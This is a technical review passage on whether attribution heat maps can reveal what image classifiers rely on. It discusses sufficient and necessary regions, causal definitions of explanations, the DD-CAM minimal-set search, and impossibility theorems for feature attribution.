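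In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on synthetic data in which the reliable feature, the shortcut and noise occupy separate pixels. They used integrated gradients to track a network's reliance on each during training. They report that the results, averaged over ten random seeds, agreed with a separate measure of how selectively individual neurons respond to each class. This is evidence that integrated gradients can compare how much groups of networks rely on each feature when the features are well separated. But they warn that attribution isn't reliable for this purpose when the features overlap, as in their dataset of coloured digits, where shape determines the label and colour is the shortcut.

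Shape raises a further problem because the evidence lies in how pixels are arranged. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The backgrounds don't predict the label, so attribution to them is an error, and the small shapes reveal which methods produce coarse maps. This is a good test of whether a map finds the object, but it is less clear which pixels of the object should score highest. A filled circle differs from a filled square along its edge and from an empty circle in its middle. A map could cover the shape exactly and still not show which of these differences the network uses.

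Blur and lightness can affect the entire image, leaving no particular region for a heat map to highlight. A method that finds every watermark could miss them completely. Even a change confined to one region may lack the brightness or sharp edges that made the watermark score highly. Clark and colleagues therefore call for benchmarks whose informative features blend into the background and match the rest of the image in brightness and contrast.

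An experimenter could test whether attribution maps distinguish colour from texture by keeping both in the same location. She could train one network on images of cows and camels in which coat colour predicts the label, and another on images in which coat texture does, then confirm what each network relies on by changing only the colour or only the texture. If both networks' maps mark the coat equally, the attribution method has located the evidence without showing whether it is colour or texture. To remove the colour shortcut from the training images, she would have to recolour the coats, because hiding them would also remove the texture.

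## Can a single heat map give the causal answer at all?

A heat map gives each region of an image one number, which may not be enough to describe what a prediction depends on. Suppose three classifiers depend on the same four patches of a goldfinch photograph in different ways. The first returns "goldfinch" if any one of the patches is visible. The second needs patches 1 and 2 together, or patches 3 and 4 together. The third needs all four. Each classifier's score is 1 when it returns the label and 0 otherwise.

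| Patches needed | Minimal sufficient regions | Minimal necessary regions | Shapley value of each patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1/4 |
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} | 1/4 |
| All four | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 1/4 |

The four patches are interchangeable in each classifier, so their Shapley values are equal and all three classifiers get the same map. Hiding patch 1 changes only the third classifier's prediction. To change the second classifier's prediction, an engineer has to hide one patch from each pair, and the map doesn't show which patches form a pair.

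A ranking also can't provide two regions that don't overlap, because its regions are the top patch, the top two patches and so on, each containing the one before. If patches 1 and 2 come first, the region {3, 4} never appears, although it produces the same prediction.

### How often several regions suffice

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet for images in which several different regions were each sufficient for a VGG network's prediction. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and hid some of them by replacing them with zeros or a heavy blur. A region counted as sufficient if it kept at least 90 per cent of the network's original confidence and no smaller part of it did. In one photograph of a goldfinch, three different regions each produced a confident "goldfinch" prediction. Two ordinary heat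 maps of the same prediction did not reveal this.

About 80 per cent of the photographs had a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, or roughly a fifth of the image. When regions could not share a patch, the widest search found only one in 79 per cent of photographs and several in 18 per cent. When two regions could share one patch, it found only one in 59 per cent and between two and five in 31 per cent. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) gives a similar figure of about 30 per cent for 5,000 photographs. (Shitole and colleagues also report averages of about two and five regions per image, which do not fit these percentages.)

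By this standard, most photographs have one main region, which is a reasonable defence of using a single heat map. But the search starts from the patches a heat map ranks highest, so it is more likely to miss regions the heat map misses. Widening the search from 3 candidate regions at a time to 15 lowered the share of photographs with only one region from 84 to 79 per cent.

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, applied a similar search to 13 networks and 5,000 photographs. They counted overlapping regions separately, so their totals are higher. They also removed patches from each sufficient region and counted the smaller parts that kept at least half of the original confidence. These are the averages per image for four of the networks:

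| Network | Sufficient regions | Patches per region | Smaller parts with at least half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T, a transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| LeViT-256, a transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

Jiang and colleagues call networks like Swin-T compositional, because their confidence falls gradually as patches are removed. Networks like LeViT-256 they call disjunctive, because any one of several small combinations of patches is enough for a confident prediction, provided the combination is complete. They trace the difference mainly to normalisation, the step that rescales the values inside a network. Batch normalisation, common in older convolutional networks, made networks less compositional than layer normalisation did.

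The averages in the last column may depend heavily on a few images. Ten regions of six patches have only 620 smaller parts between them, so ConvNeXt-T's average of 5,360 must come largely from images with much bigger regions, or from counting some parts more than once.

### Defining causes through masks

Kelly and Chockler define sufficient and necessary regions using the theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of particular events. Their causal model has one variable Vᵢ for each pixel, equal to 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked. The output O is 1 if the classifier gives the masked image the same label as the original image, and 0 otherwise. They intervene by setting some of the pixel variables, then record O.

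A masking function g can replace masked pixels with a constant colour or with pixels from another image. Kelly and Chockler set every masked value to 0 in their experiments. Because g is part of the causal model, changing the replacement values can change which regions count as causes. If the fully masked image already gets the original label, the minimal sufficient region is empty.

In this theory, a set of variables is an actual cause of an outcome if changing the set would have changed the outcome and changing only part of it would not have. The full definition also allows other variables to be held at their actual values, but this makes no difference in this simple model. The definition picks out the minimal necessary regions when applied to the full photograph and the minimal sufficient regions when applied to the fully masked one. A complete explanation is a region that is both sufficient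 (O = 1 when only that region is visible) and necessary (O = 0 when only that region is masked), with no smaller part that is both.

For the second goldfinch classifier, {1, 2} is sufficient, {1, 3} is necessary and {1, 2, 3} is complete. Any other set of three patches is also complete, so even a complete explanation need not be unique. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the same definitions of sufficient and complete explanations but reverses the coding, so that 1 means masked.

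### The ladybug that becomes a newt

A region that is sufficient for a label can stop being sufficient when more of the photograph is visible. In Kelly and Chockler's study, one region of a ladybug photograph is enough for the label "ladybug", but adding a few pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt. When the whole photograph is visible, the classifier labels it "ladybug" again, with a confidence of 0.46.

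A classifier is monotonic if revealing more pixels can never remove a label that a region has produced. The ladybug example shows that this network is not monotonic, because the sufficient region produces the label against a black background, but revealing other parts of the photograph can change that label.

In a monotonic classifier, every sufficient region overlaps every necessary one. If they didn't overlap, one could show the sufficient region while hiding the necessary one, and the label would have to both stay and change. Without monotonicity, the two regions can be completely separate, so it may take one map to show what produces the label and another to show what would remove it.

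Kelly and Chockler also give a stricter condition, which requires the classifier to keep its label whichever pixels outside the region are visible. The ladybug region fails this condition. Confirming that a region passes is much harder than finding a failure, because with ten of 49 patches fixed, there are about 550 billion ways to show or hide the other 39. Even their basic definitions lead to problems that no known algorithm solves quickly in every case, so their software approximates.

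### How large the regions are

The software, called ReX, ranks pixels by an estimate of their causal influence and reveals them in that order until the network gives the label. Averaged over three networks and three collections of photographs, about 4 per cent of the image was enough with ReX's ranking, compared with about 14 per cent with LIME's. With Grad-CAM's ranking, the figure was about 5 per cent on a ResNet-50 but 61 per cent on a Swin transformer. These sizes depend on the ranking as well as the network, because a poor ranking adds unnecessary pixels before the useful ones.

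Region size also varied between networks. ResNet-50 generally had the smallest sufficient and complete regions. MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, had much larger sufficient regions than ResNet-50, and Swin had slightly larger complete regions than MobileNet.

The 4 per cent is much smaller than the fifth of the image in Shitole and colleagues' study, partly because Kelly and Chockler's basic definition ignores confidence. A tiny patch of the wash basin photograph could therefore qualify. To address this, they define a δ-confident explanation, which must keep at least a share δ of the original confidence. Another reason is the use of single pixels, since a few scattered pixels might produce a label by accident. Jiang and colleagues search coarse patches to avoid this.

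A 1-complete explanation is a complete explanation that gives the same confidence as the full image. These explanations were far larger, covering 53 per cent of the image with ReX, 54 per cent with LIME and 59 per cent with Grad-CAM. For the wash basin image, the 1-complete explanation covered 82 per cent. A smaller complete region gave a confidence of 0.757, and adding pixels lowered it to the full image's 0.6, even though the network labelled the added pixels "wash basin" when given them alone.

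Kelly and Chockler regard a 1-complete region as equivalent to the whole image to the classifier, but the region only has to match the image on one label and its confidence. The software adds pixels until the confidences match to four decimal places, so the size of the region may depend as much on this stopping rule as on the evidence. A random ranking of the pixels would be a useful control.

### Searching for a minimal set inside the network

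*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) searches for a minimal sufficient set among a network's internal units instead of the image's pixels. In a convolutional network, the units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. In a vision transformer, they are the patch tokens entering the final block, which are lists of numbers that represent image patches. Setting a unit to zero removes it, so no pixels in the photograph need to be replaced.

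The search comes from delta debugging, a technique that programmers use to reduce an input that crashes a program to the part responsible:

1. Start with all the units and split them into two groups.
2. Set one group to zero and run the rest of the network. If the label stays the same, discard the group and return to step 1 with the remaining units. Otherwise, restore the group and try the next one.
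3. If the network needs every group, split the units into twice as many groups, down to single units, and repeat step 2.
4. Stop when removing any single unit would change the label.

In Khadka and colleagues' example, the network needs only units 2 and 4 of eight. The search first discards units 5 to 8. It can't discard either half of the remaining four, so it tests these units one at a time and discards unit 1. After another failed attempt with larger groups, it discards unit 3 and stops with {2, 4}.

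The result is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any one unit changes the label. It isn't necessarily the smallest sufficient set, and the search returns only one set when there are several. If the patches in the second goldfinch classifier were units, the search would discard {1, 2} first and return {3, 4}. Numbering the patches differently would give {1, 2} instead.

A 1-minimal set can even contain a smaller sufficient set. Suppose one unit favours rival label A over rival B and another does the opposite. Removing either unit could change the label to one of the rivals, but removing both would restore the balance between the rivals and keep the original label. The search might keep both units because it never tests removing them together.

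For networks whose last layer adds up the units' contributions, Khadka and colleagues use a shortcut that tests each unit once. They say the result is still 1-minimal, but this can fail when a unit counts against the label. Suppose three units change the label's lead over its rival by +1, +1.5 and −2, for a total of +0.5. Removing the first or second unit makes the lead negative, so the search keeps both. It then discards the third, which leaves a lead of 2.5. The set is not 1-minimal, because either remaining unit would now be enough alone to keep the label ahead, but the shortcut doesn't retest them.

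Transformers raise another difficulty because the search always keeps the summary token, from which the network computes its prediction. By the final block, this token has already collected information from the whole image, so a patch token may be unnecessary there even if the network used that part of the image earlier.

To make a heat map, Khadka and colleagues weight each remaining unit by how much its removal lowers the label's score, then enlarge the combined activity to the size of the photograph. The guarantee applies to the set of units, not to the pixels that the map highlights. On 1,000 chest X-rays, the maps overlapped with radiologists' boxes more than those of seven related methods did. The overlap (the shared area divided by the total area covered by map and box) was 0.263, compared with 0.181 for the next best method. The higher overlap shows better agreement with the radiologists,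 but the network might not use the same evidence.

### What an attribution map cannot settle

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on what anyone can infer from the maps of a large family of methods, those that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the output, a property introduced with integrated gradients and unrelated to Kelly and Chockler's complete explanations. It is linear if its map for the sum of two functions is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, because their scores need not add up to the change in the output.

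The theorem concerns questions about what happens near the image, such as whether the output would rise if a pixel became slightly brighter. Similar questions arise when someone wants to know whether a feature is spurious, or what to change to get a different decision. Two functions of one pixel's brightness show the problem:

| Brightness | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
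| Output of B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The pixel's brightness is 0.5 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Integrated gradients and SHAP both give the pixel a score of 0.5 for A and for B, because each output rises from 0 to 0.5 between the baseline and the photograph. But making the pixel brighter than 0.5 raises A's output and lowers B's.

Any rule for reading the map must answer "rises" with the same probability p for both functions, so it is right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B. The two probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for complete and linear methods, any rule's lowest success rates on the two kinds of function add up to at most 1.

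This requires a class of possible classifiers rich enough to contain functions like A and B, whose behaviour close to the image isn't determined by their values at the image and the baseline. Piecewise linear functions can behave this way, and neural networks can represent them. The class of linear models isn't rich enough. If the function were known to be linear, its slope would have to be 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the map would be enough to answer the question.

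Running the classifier also answers the question. At a brightness of 0.6, A returns 0.7 and B returns 0.3. The theorem limits only what someone can learn from the map, so they can still learn more by changing the image and observing the output. However, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that answering a question about ten pixels this way takes about 20,000 runs of the classifier, 20 times as many as a LIME map with 1,000 masks.

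### Are real classifiers better behaved?

Because the theorem describes the worst case, and training might rarely produce functions like B, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. Attribution methods often did little better than guessing. But the tests treated single pixels as features. The effect of one pixel may be small and more erratic than that of a cow's whole head, so the experiments don't show how well maps of larger regions would do.

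Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, examine how well behaved a function must be for an explanation of it to be informative. They start with all the functions that could have produced a prediction, then keep only those that would also have produced the explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original, meaning less able to fit random labels.

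By this definition, a plain gradient is informative if we know the function is linear, because the gradient then determines the whole function. If the function may also contain tiny, steep ripples, the gradient is not informative, because it may describe only the ripple at that point. The same is true if we know only that the function is differentiable. The gradient is informative if we also know that the function's slope and curvature are small.

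"Not informative" is a narrower conclusion than it sounds, because the measure is based on how functions behave across the data and doesn't count facts that hold only at the photograph itself. Günther and colleagues also developed their theory for tabular data, although they point out that it fits what researchers have seen in images, where the gradients of attack-resistant networks are often easier to interpret. In the DiffROAR results of Shah and colleagues, adversarial training likewise made gradients much better at finding informative pixels. A developer could therefore support an attribution map by showing that the network is smooth around the photograph, or that the map stays the same for slightly altered copies.

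But smoothness doesn't remove redundancy. Consider one model that averages the two nearly identical features from the earlier example, and another that uses only one of them. Both are perfectly smooth and make almost the same predictions, but a faithful map credits two features in the first model and one in the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that equally good models can rank such features in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model can't also be stable across them. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical, so retraining the same network could reverse their order on the map without changing the network's accuracy.
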